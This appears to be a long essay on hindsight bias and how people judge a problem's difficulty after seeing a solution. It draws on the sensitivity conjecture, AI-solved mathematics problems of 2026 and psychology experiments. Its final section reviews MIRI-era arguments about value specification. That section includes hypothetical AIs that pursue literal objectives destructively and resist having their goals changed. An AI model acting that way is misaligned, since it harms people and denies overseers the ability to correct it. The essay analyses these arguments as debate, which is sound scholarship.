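The conjecture is about functions that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1, as a row of on-off sensors might determine whether an alarm sounds. For each setting of the sensors, we can count how many would reverse the alarm if switched alone. The largest such count for any setting is the function's *sensitivity*. *Block sensitivity* instead counts non-overlapping blocks of sensors that would each reverse the alarm if the whole block were switched. It is never smaller than the sensitivity, and Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured around 1990 that it is at most some fixed power of the sensitivity. Researchers had already tied many other measures of a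 function's complexity to one another in this way, but nobody could do it for sensitivity. The best upper bound on block sensitivity was exponential in the sensitivity, although the largest gap anyone had found was only quadratic.

In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial showed that answering a question about cubes would settle the sensitivity conjecture. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and half of them can be selected so that no edge joins two selected corners. The question was whether selecting one more than half forces some selected corner to have many selected neighbours. Fan Chung and three colleagues had found selections of that size in which no selected corner has more than about √*n* selected neighbours, but they could prove only that some selected corner must have at least roughly half the logarithm of *n*.

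The problem stayed there. In 2010 Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, invited readers of his blog to attack it together, and in 2011 Pooya Hatami, Raghav Kulkarni and Denis Pankratov published a survey of its many equivalent forms. The written record is therefore good evidence that specialists knew the problem, wanted a solution and had tried to find one.

Huang proved that some selected corner always has at least √*n* selected neighbours. A version that Shalev Ben-David posted within days is shorter still:

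1. Make a table with a row and a column for every corner. Enter 0 where two corners are not joined, and 1 or −1 where they are. Start with A₁, which has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. To get Aₙ, put Aₙ₋₁ in the top left quarter, −Aₙ₋₁ in the bottom right, and the identity matrix I in the other two.
2. Multiplying Aₙ by itself gives *n* times I, so Aₙ can only stretch its eigenvectors by √*n* or −√*n*. The diagonal entries add up to 0, so the two cases are equally common, and the vectors stretched by √*n* form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹.
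3. The vectors that are zero outside the selected corners form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. The two dimensions add up to more than 2ⁿ, so some nonzero vector *v* is in both spaces.
4. Choose the corner where *v* has its largest entry, ignoring signs. √*n* times that entry is a sum of entries at neighbouring corners, with signs. Only selected neighbours contribute, and none contributes more than the largest entry, so there must be at least √*n* of them.

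It follows that block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of sensitivity. (The exact relation is still a research question. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists an AI result from October 2026 showing that the gap can be more than quadratic.)

A second-year student can check these steps, and the linear algebra was more than a century old in 2019. But Huang took more than six years to find them, according to a comment he later left on Aaronson's blog. He heard of the problem in late 2012 and within a few weeks had tried every combinatorial technique he knew, without improving the old bound. For years he came back to it whenever he learned a new tool. In June 2019, while writing a grant proposal in a Madrid hotel, he realised that he could put minus signs in the table.

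The choice of signs shows how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. A four-dimensional cube has 32 edges, so there are about 4.3 billion ways to give each edge a plus or a minus. Only one in 131,072 of them makes the second step work. In five dimensions, only about one in 560 trillion does. Nobody would search at random, and the hardest part was probably thinking of using signs at all. Like the European patent examiner's chemist, specialists *could* have found the proof in 1992, but they had no particular reason to try this idea before the many others that failed.

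Experts who had struggled with the sensitivity conjecture did not start calling it easy once it was proved. After reading the proof, Aaronson wrote that the conjecture had been one of the most frustrating and embarrassing open problems in the field, and also that he could hardly imagine a simpler proof. This fits the puzzle experiments, in which people who had tried and failed to solve a problem still rated it as hard after seeing the answer. People who first meet the conjecture in a lecture, immediately followed by its proof, are the ones likely to underrate its difficulty.

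### Findings that seem obvious once reported

Survey results can look obvious as soon as someone reports them. In a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large study from the Second World War that some critics had dismissed as expensive common sense, Paul Lazarsfeld presented invented findings that were the opposite of the real ones. One was that soldiers were keener to go home during the fighting than after the German surrender, which seems obvious because nobody wants to be killed. In fact, they were keener to go home after the surrender, which is just as easy to explain, because the men saw no reason to stay once the war was over.

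Lazarsfeld picked the findings himself and recorded nobody's answers, so his review is a demonstration, not an experiment. Daphna Baratz ran such an experiment at Stanford in 1983, in which students read either a true finding (for example, that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times) or its opposite. They tended to rate whichever version they read as one they would have predicted.

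Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff tested how people judge laboratory results in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). In one of their examples, a researcher injects a virgin rat with blood from a rat that has just given birth, to see whether it will behave like a mother. Some participants imagined that the first trial had come out a certain way and estimated how likely further trials were to agree with it. Others read that the first trial really had come out that way and made the same estimate. The second group was more confident that the result would happen again.

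Unlike in Fischhoff's first Gurkha experiment, both groups reasoned from the same result, so the second group had no extra evidence to justify its confidence. The difference shrank when people also had to explain how the opposite result could have happened. A reviewer who finds a paper's main result unsurprising could try the same exercise before calling it obvious.

### Mathematicians and the AI results of 2026

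In 2026 AI systems solved so many well-known open problems that researchers can compare what mathematicians wrote shortly before a solution with what they wrote shortly after. On 6 October alone, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

The process Rota described has become very fast. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* switches satisfies a list of rules that each involve three switches. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT must take exponential time, at least 2 to the power *cn* for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released AI-generated proofs that this is false.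 Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and his group prepared a clearer one before the release, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time (Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's). An 18-page version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which they call elementary and self-contained, appeared a month after the announcements, according to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

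Mazor and Pass knew that the hypothesis was false and had several proofs to study, so their 18-page paper is weak evidence of how hard it was to refute. Older records are more useful for that. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, published on the blog Computational Complexity in November 2026, contains a text that had gone unpublished for about two years. The text deals with two related conjectures. One was that no method of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero is substantially faster than *n*² steps, and the other was a similar claim about shortest paths in networks. The text describes both as widely believed, partly because many people had looked for faster methods and failed. AI results had made it out of date by the time it was published, and the author introduced it as dated and said that this was the point.

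People who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, so their failures are evidence that a proof is hard to find, but not that a counterexample is. The blog post *Humans Solve Erdos Problem* gives several reasons why the sum-product conjecture went unrefuted for so long. The ideas needed to refute it already existed, but the right combination was hard to find. The techniques came from a branch of number theory that people in the area do not normally use, and most of them thought the conjecture was true.

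Some experts have published accounts of how their expectations turned out to be wrong. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he quotes that passage and admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself within five years. Another post on the blog, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), concerns how fast computers can multiply large matrices. In October an AI result had lowered the exponent in the running time to 2.25. The author recalls expecting either a further improvement or a long silence, and says a proof that 2.25 was optimal "never occurred to me". Such a proof appeared in November. The author recalled this expectation afterwards, though only a month later, so it is weaker evidence than Fortnow's, which was published in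 2022.

Fields also seem to re-rate problems after some are solved, most clearly in the case of the hundreds left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Many are obscure, and Scientific American quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that most are individual problems whose solutions need not have broader implications. According to Zocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, people began to assume after AI had solved some that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles nobody had tried. On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs the main database of these problems, published a list of ten, partly to correct that impression. One was the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom chose it as a problem that had resisted intensive study.

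OpenAI announced an AI solution 34 days later. This is consistent with Bloom's claim that the problem was hard for the people who had tried and failed to solve it since 1946. The solution didn't persuade everyone that the problem had been easy. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far, and that human researchers adapted its technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Bloom's list may have discouraged people from calling the problem trivial, because they could look up what he had written about it in April.

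The reactions to the October release were more mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, and adds that some people were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important. His account of their claims is second-hand, and a problem can be unimportant without being easy. Fortnow also lowered his rating of recent progress on his own open questions. He had written a post about it, and the day after OpenAI's release he introduced those results as "far less important". They hadn't become easier in a week, but there were now much more impressive results to compare them with.

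Others objected to playing the results down. Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that critics who pointed out the results' lack of direct practical use misunderstood how mathematical progress works, since people who absorbed the new ideas would find uses for some of them. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees journal editors moving towards judging mathematics by its quality, regardless of who or what produced it.

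AI-written proofs can make a problem seem easier or harder than it was. Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains of one that explains the routine setup at length and then introduces the crucial step as if it were the obvious thing to do. A less expert reader could easily miss that the step was hard. *Even more on AI and math* describes the opposite experience, with an AI proof that settled one of its author's own open problems. The proof was so hard to read that the author wondered whether the problem really needed something that complicated.

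### Measuring difficulty without looking at the solution

AI also lets mathematicians get a proof without seeing the search for it. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) points out that they used to spend many hours on guesses that turned out to be wrong, but can now give a problem to a model and wait an hour or two. Someone who gets a proof this way is like the students who saw an anagram together with its answer. If most solutions arrive like that, a field will have few people left who remember struggling with its problems.

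The models' failed attempts could fill the gap, but outsiders have seen few of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. They also report that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total is about 32 hours per solved problem. This is still very little, but more than ten times the figure for the successful attempts alone.

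How often papers mentioned a problem while it was open is a measure that can't change after the problem is solved, however easy the solution now looks. Fame is a rougher version of the same measure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved it in November 2026, so the problems AI has been solving include at least one that people cared about. But mentions and fame are better evidence of interest than of difficulty. Papers mentioned the Exponential Time Hypothesis mainly because their results assumed it, and papers can cite an assumption often even if few people have tried to refute it.

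ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has a similar limitation. It has language models compare problems in pairs for importance, and solved problems keep their original ranks. The most direct record of search effort comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. If AI solves one, we know that people had already tried it. But the benchmark includes only problems whose solutions a computer program can check, so it may not represent the rest of mathematics. An "open" label alone shows much less about search effort. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of the 111 Erdős problems that Bloom's database moved to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 had been solved years earlier without his knowing.

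### When machines can do it

AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in *Machines Who Think* (1979), and chess is the usual example. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not.

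Hofstadter had learned something real about what chess requires, because Deep Blue was plainly not a general intelligence. But that is a separate question from how hard the machine was to build, which took the field almost fifty years from Claude Shannon's first paper on computer chess. People who repeat the complaint and people who dismiss it often confuse the two.

Similar statements about mathematics appeared in 2026. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product "was always" human understanding. William Thurston had already argued in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that mathematicians should judge their work by how far it helps people understand mathematics. So the idea was not invented as an excuse once machines could prove theorems, although more people may find it convincing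 now.

### Problems that looked easy and were not

Fields also revise their estimates of difficulty upwards. In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, expected substantial progress on computer vision within two months. His plan for a "Summer Vision Project" was for a group of summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. They were to separate objects from their background first, and by the end of August the program was supposed to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

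Getting computers to recognize objects in photographs took decades. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, the winner was a breakthrough, yet its five best guesses still missed the right label about 15% of the time. Hans Moravec had explained part of the problem in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already play board games at an adult level, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was extremely hard. People see without effort because they have eyes and a visual cortex, so they had no sense of how much work their brains were doing. Readers similarly underestimate how hard a short proof was to find because they already have the answer.

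The story of the summer project has also become simpler in hindsight. In a popular version, Papert's colleague Marvin Minsky told a single undergraduate to connect a camera to a computer and have it describe what it saw. Papert's actual plan was overconfident, but it divided the work among a group and covered only part of a visual system.

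## Telling a corrected estimate from a biased one

Someone who rates a problem as easier after seeing its solution may be right. The solution is evidence of how long the route to the answer had to be and which tools it required. Sometimes a problem looked hard only because nearly everyone had tried the wrong approach, as when mathematicians spent years trying to prove conjectures that were false. People who then expect similar problems to be easier have learned something, and dismissing their new estimate as hindsight bias would be a mistake.

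### Hindsight bias as a side effect of learning

Some psychologists go further and treat the bias itself as a sign of learning. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?*, propose that people who can't remember an earlier judgment work it out again from what they know about the subject. By then, learning the answer has changed what they know.

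In *How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past*, Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) illustrate the model with a colleague, Peter, who bet on Al Gore to win the 2000 US presidential election and later remembered betting on George W. Bush. In the model, Peter compares the candidates on one clue at a time, starting with the one he trusts most, and stops at the first clue that separates them. He knew nothing useful about the first clue, the economy. On the second, charisma, he knew that Gore was supposed to lack it but knew nothing about Bush. The third didn't help because neither man was the sitting president. The fourth favoured Gore, whose party was in power, so Peter bet on him. After Bush won, Peter came to assume that Bush had charisma. When he tried to recall his bet, he went through the same clues, stopped at charisma, and concluded that he had picked Bush.

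In an early test of the model, reported in *Cognitive Reconstruction in Hindsight*, Hertwig and Hoffrage taught people some facts about the fat, calories and protein in 36 foods, then asked them which of two foods contained more cholesterol. In a later session they revealed the answers and asked people to recall their choices. The model correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a remembered choice would move towards the answer, move away from it or stay the same. It did slightly better, at 87%, for people who never learned the answers, so much of its success may come from predicting that people would repeat their first choice. In a harder test, reported in the 2000 paper, the model accounted for about 75% of the cases in which people's memories shifted in either direction. Helping people to retrieve what they had known earlier also reduced the bias, as the model predicts.

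This kind of updating can improve later judgments. Hertwig and colleagues simulated people judging which of two German cities was larger. After feedback, the average share of correct answers rose from 64.1% to 68.8%. Accuracy also improved across all 3,321 pairs of cities, although the feedback had covered only 41 of them.

But updating can also create false beliefs. Someone who knows that the taller candidate usually wins might conclude from Bush's win that he was taller than Gore, which he wasn't. When the researchers reanalysed one of the experiments from 2000, they found that about a third of the updated information was wrong.

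The simulations also suggest that a small hindsight bias is not a sign of good judgment. Simulated people with many false beliefs about the cities made worse choices at first than those with none (about 60% correct versus 67%), but showed less hindsight bias.

### What people know now and what they could have known then

Learning justifies a new estimate for the next problem, but it doesn't justify misreporting the old one. Peter may have understood elections better after 2000, but he had still bet on Gore. Similarly, a solution can support the claim that current methods can solve problems like this without supporting the claim that specialists should have seen that in 2010.

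When something goes badly, it is easy to confuse learning that a risk was greater than expected with showing that people should have foreseen it. Robert Falcon Scott and his four companions died in 1912 on their way back from the South Pole. The historian Roland Huntford later questioned many of Scott's decisions and asked how the team could have been so unprepared for the cold. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon compared the team's weather records with 17 years of data from Antarctic weather stations. She concluded that they had met an extremely rare cold spell and that their plan would have worked in a normal year. Scott's death gave later expeditions good reason to prepare for such cold, but it doesn't show that his own planning was careless.

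The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that people can also be right to revise their view of what was reasonable at the time. His reasons are that people looking back rarely have all the evidence that was available then, and that evidence usually points towards the truth. Learning that something happened is therefore a reason to think the missing evidence favoured it.

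The second reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because they may be unsure what it supports. Suppose someone analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two formulas is correct. One gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer and the other 0.1%, so they settle on 50%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, they should become almost certain that the first formula is correct and that the data therefore supported a high probability all along.

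The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* makes a similar argument about memory. Suppose a forecaster can't remember whether she gave an event a 40% or a 70% chance, and considers both equally likely. If her forecasts are usually accurate, events she rates at 70% happen more often than events she rates at 40%. Learning that this event happened should therefore raise her best guess of her forecast from 55% to about 59%. If she finds an old email that records the number, she no longer needs to guess.

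The law review essay *Hindsight Evidence* applies the idea to trials. It argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision and proposes a way for courts to decide how much weight to give the outcome.

Hedden accepts that people may revise their views too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Researchers can test whether they do, because justified revisions should on average make people's estimates of the earlier view more accurate. In the market experiment by Camerer and colleagues, knowing the outcome made those estimates less accurate. Hedden's argument is therefore strongest when few records survive. Dated forecasts, where they exist, are better evidence of what people thought than anything a reader can infer from the outcome.

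### Two ways to check a lower estimate

One check is to give the problem to people who haven't seen the answer and see whether they succeed as often as the new estimate implies. Someone who has just seen the solution to the nine-dot puzzle might say that half of all people would find it within ten minutes. If that were true, the chance that no more than one of twenty newcomers would succeed is about one in 50,000. In most experiments, fewer than one in twenty people solve it, so the estimate is clearly wrong. Even five newcomers can help test an estimate, because at a true success rate of one half they would all fail only about 3% of the time.

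If the new solvers have today's methods, the check tests whether the problem is easy now. Testing whether it was within reach in 2010 requires limiting them to the methods of that time. The answers can differ, as they did for the nine-dot puzzle, which far more people solved after some preparation.

For research problems, the check works best soon after the solution appears, while some specialists still haven't heard of it.

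The other check is whether similar problems are now solved faster. If a wrong approach was holding people back, the right one should work on other problems too. The technique from the AI solution to the unit distance problem passed this check within a week. If a new idea solves only one problem, that problem may have been easier than people thought, but this is little evidence of how hard the others are.

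Researchers should list the similar problems before finding out which ones get solved, because afterwards it is easy to see a resemblance among those that were. A famous success also attracts people to neighbouring problems, which may then be solved sooner only because more people are working on them. Comparing person-years of work per solution, rather than calendar years, reduces the error this causes.

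*Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (2023) describes a laboratory version of the second check. People estimated quantities such as the populations of countries, learned the true figures, and then tried to remember their first estimates. They showed hindsight bias, but they also became better at estimating quantities they had received no feedback on. In a second experiment, improving people's general sense of the numbers was enough to produce hindsight bias. People can therefore learn from an outcome and still misreport what they used to think, so better new estimates are not evidence that they remember the old ones correctly.

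### How forgetting a surprise leads people to learn too little

Fischhoff has long argued that hindsight bias makes it harder to learn from the past. In 1982 he wrote that people use past events to test their beliefs about how the world works, and that these tests are "inordinately weak" if people underestimate how surprising the events were.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen with a solved problem. Suppose a class of problems is either easy or hard for current methods, and each possibility starts at 50%. Before anyone solves one, informed people think that a given problem has a 0.8 chance of being solved within five years if the class is easy, and a 0.2 chance if it is hard. Then someone solves it in that time. The probability that the class is easy becomes

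(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The solution was four times as probable if the class was easy as if it was hard. This factor of four is the *likelihood ratio*, and the further it is from 1, the more the observation should change someone's beliefs.

Now suppose that someone remembers the two chances according to the curse-of-knowledge formula, with a *w* of 0.5. Because they know the problem was solved, the informed forecast is 1, and each remembered chance moves halfway towards it. They remember 0.9 instead of 0.8 for the easy class, and 0.6 instead of 0.2 for the hard one. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and they end up only 60% confident that the class is easy, because the solution is weak evidence of easiness if it seems to have been likely even for hard problems.

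| How the person remembers the chances | Solution if the class is easy | Solution if the class is hard | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the class is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| With the odds doubled | 0.89 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 73% |
| With *w* = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| With *w* = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |

The row with doubled odds is probably the most realistic, because knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it in Fischhoff's experiments with the Gurkha war and other events. But those participants estimated one overall chance, and people might misremember two conditional chances differently. Someone who misremembered only the chance for the easy class, and remembered it as too high, would learn slightly too much.

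The loss grows over several solutions. If three problems of the class are solved, and their solutions are independent given whether the class is easy, someone who remembers the chances correctly becomes about 98% confident that it is easy, while someone with a *w* of 0.5 becomes 77% confident. People with the bias also learn too little from failure. If the problem stays open for five years, the probability that the class is easy should fall to 20%, but with a *w* of 0.5 it falls only to 40%.

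### Whether the bias impairs learning in practice

Hospital case conferences are often given as an example of the harm hindsight bias does. A doctor works through a difficult case in front of an audience, and a pathologist then reveals the diagnosis, which often contradicts the doctor's. *Hindsight*, by Collins, quotes a passage in which many listeners decide that the diagnosis was easy and criticise the presenter, so they don't learn from the case. This account of how learning fails is plausible, but it doesn't measure how well the listeners diagnose their next patients.

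Fischhoff still held a version of his view in 2025, when *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* warned that in extreme cases people could face "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". Hertwig and colleagues reply that people show hindsight bias because they have learned from the outcome. Both sides can be right, because someone who moves from 50% to 60% in the example has learned something, but less than the evidence justified.

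There are few direct tests. In 2007 Blank and colleagues found "surprisingly little research" on the question. In a later test, reported in the conference poster *Does Hindsight Bias Impair Learning?* (Quinn, Pezzo and Foster, 2018), 88 people spent an hour learning to tell apart paintings by Cézanne, Degas and Morisot. For some pictures, they estimated how likely each artist was to be the painter, learned the answer, and then tried to recall their estimates. For others, they saw the answer at once and rated how obvious it was.

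People whose memories shifted more towards the answers did worse on a final test with new paintings. But this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the obviousness ratings and other measures. They concluded that hindsight bias seems unrelated to learning. People who found the answers more obvious did better on the test, probably because they really were better at recognising the artists.

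This is weak evidence against Fischhoff's argument. The experiment was small and didn't vary the bias, so it can't show what would happen if people had less of it. The participants also practised recognising a style, which they could do without noticing that they had been wrong. Fischhoff is concerned with people who hold a theory and need a surprise to make them question it.

It is also unclear how often researchers forget that their own results surprised them. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 people presenting posters at conferences. If researchers come to see their results as expected, and preregistering a prediction prevents this, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected. The study found no relation (a correlation of −0.01), and Blank and colleagues now think that psychologists have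 overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The result could also be explained by researchers filing a prediction and never looking at it again.

### How an easy-looking solution leads people to learn too much

The calculation so far assumed that people learn only from the fact that someone solved the problem. Many people also read the solution, find it easy, and make the opposite mistake by treating that feeling as a sample of how hard the unsolved problems are.

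Suppose that 90% of solved problems from an easy class look easy once people know the answer, but so do 80% of those from a hard class, because a clear explanation makes almost anything look easy. Looking easy then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Someone who was 80% confident that a class is easy should become about 82% confident after seeing one solved problem from it that looks easy. But if they wrongly believe that only 30% of hard problems look easy afterwards, they will use a ratio of 3 and become 92% confident.

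People who judge the solved problems correctly can still misjudge the open ones if the class contains both easy and hard problems. Suppose 60 of 100 open problems are easy and 40 are hard, with the same chances of being solved within five years as before. On average, researchers will solve 48 of the easy problems and 8 of the hard ones. About 86% of the solved problems were easy, but only 12 of the 44 unsolved problems (27%) are. Anyone who treats the solved problems as typical of the open ones will be far too optimistic, and feeling that the solutions were obvious will make this worse.

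Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing a result makes people too confident that it will happen again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Slovic and Fischhoff found this with laboratory results, and that Chen and colleagues repeated their study with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found little sign of the effect in experiments with 112 online workers and 166 students. Participants read about four psychology studies, with or without the results, and judged how likely the results were to repeat. Seeing the results reliably changed these judgments in only one of eight comparisons. But all participants first had to explain how each study could have turned out differently, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias.

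The two mistakes can also cancel out. Someone who forgets how surprising the solution was reaches 60% instead of 80%. If they then give the feeling of ease a likelihood ratio of 3, they arrive at 82%, which is about right. Knowing that a person has hindsight bias is therefore not enough to tell whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic about the open problems. That depends on whether they draw conclusions from the fact that a solution appeared or from how easy it looks.

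## What alignment researchers called hard before 2023 and what they said afterwards

Some researchers who warn most strongly about AI used to illustrate the danger with machines that cause a disaster by carrying out a wish literally. Language models usually do what people mean, and since 2023 critics have asked these researchers to admit that part of the problem was easier than they thought. Many reply that they never considered this part hard. If they are right, the models' good behavior is little evidence about the dangers that worry them, but if they are misremembering, they have missed a chance to learn from a surprise.

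The dispute is about *value specification*, which means stating or extracting what people want in a form that developers could direct an AI system to pursue. Most of the texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Nate Soares later ran it, and Rob Bensinger worked there. The best-documented criticism is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong.

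To recover an earlier view, it helps to start with a question about a specific date. Here the question could be whether, at the end of 2019, these researchers thought it would be hard to build, before AI became dangerous, a system that judges everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and reports its judgments to its developers. That date is shortly before the language model GPT-3 changed many people's minds. The question leaves out whether the system would care about those outcomes, because both sides agree that MIRI always thought making it care would be hard.

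### Genies and wishes, 2007 to 2013

The oldest text is a parable from 2007. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Someone in a wheelchair uses it to get their mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it her photo and sets it to favor futures in which she is far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

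The essay shows that Yudkowsky thought human values were too complicated for a short formula. It doesn't show what he expected an AI to understand, since the Outcome Pump understands nothing. In May 2024 he added a note objecting that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and that his point was about how much an AI would have to *want*, not what it could predict or understand. This fits the original ending, where the only safe genie is one that shares the user's values.

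But people close to Yudkowsky did use the Outcome Pump to describe AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, retold the story in *Value is Complex and Fragile* in 2012. He told readers to think of an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump rather than a super-butler, and wrote that a mind that had not evolved with ours "wouldn't know what not to do". Readers therefore had some grounds for taking the parable as a warning about what AI would fail to understand.

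Barnett found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky quoted the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky called it well said and hoped to remember it. The remark was a quip, but it is one of the few statements in the record that compare the difficulty of understanding language with that of anything else.

The title of Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* sums up MIRI's later reply, although he wrote it before he worked there. The essay responds to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that an AI too confused to understand what people mean would also be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger answered that a superintelligent AI would understand what people mean but might have no reason to act on it, because programmers have to write the goals of the first, limited version, and the system keeps those goals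 as it becomes more capable.

Both sides can cite this essay. Bensinger expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he did not expect the early version to. He wrote that programming an AI to fully understand an instruction to be friendly "seems at least as difficult as just programming Friendliness into it". His argument assumes that programmers must fix an AI's goals before it can understand them. With language models, the order is reversed, because they learn from ordinary text to interpret everyday requests before developers train them to be helpful.

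### Papers, brooms and robots, 2015 to 2020

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) is the clearest early statement that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without adopting them. Soares wrote that people do not give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. He thought that specifying values by hand was "difficult if not impossible". But so is writing rules for recognising a cat, and programmers can train a system to recognise one.

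Soares also described a problem that looks easier now. Suppose a system learns what to value from labeled examples in which every happy-looking figure is a real person. It might ask its operators about wind for a week and elevation for another, and ask whether the figures need brains only after the operators had lost interest. A current language model would hardly need to ask about brains. But Soares added that a system with a good model of humans might already have this information, and that the hard part would be designing it to use the information in the right way.

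MIRI released the paper in January 2015 and a revised version in May 2016. In the revision, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett cites this as evidence that MIRI expected it to be hard to get values out of data about people. Bensinger replied that Soares meant finding the part of an AI's internal model that represents what a person wants, and connecting it to the AI's own goals in a way that survives changes to the model. Bensinger's reading is better because the surrounding text is about that problem.

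MIRI's research plans give Barnett firmer support. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) made value specification one of three main research areas. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) named two major technical obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective, and building systems that behave well even when the objective is slightly wrong. Researchers are unlikely to call a problem a major obstacle if they expect it to be easy.

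In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse has the broom fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. The transcript, posted as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, gives two reasons for the flood. Mickey's objective left out other things he cares about, and the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. Even when that probability is 99.9%, the broom keeps fetching water in case there is a leak.

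A long footnote in MIRI's version of the talk contains the best evidence for both sides. In 2017 Soares accepted that smarter-than-human systems would probably understand language, but wrote that this knowledge would not automatically change their objectives. He listed "Do What I Mean" as a further difficulty, because "we wouldn't know how to precisely specify this idea in lines of code". But in the main text he said that the most important part of alignment was being able to check whether a system's internal targets match the intended ones.

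People outside MIRI also expected understanding to come late. Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017) describes a possibly brief period for giving an AI its goals, when it is smart enough to understand them but not yet smart enough to stop anyone from changing them. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Barnett discusses, came out in March 2023, and developers were still retraining their models in late 2026. If GPT-4 understood everyday goals well enough for this period to have begun, the period has already lasted more than three years.

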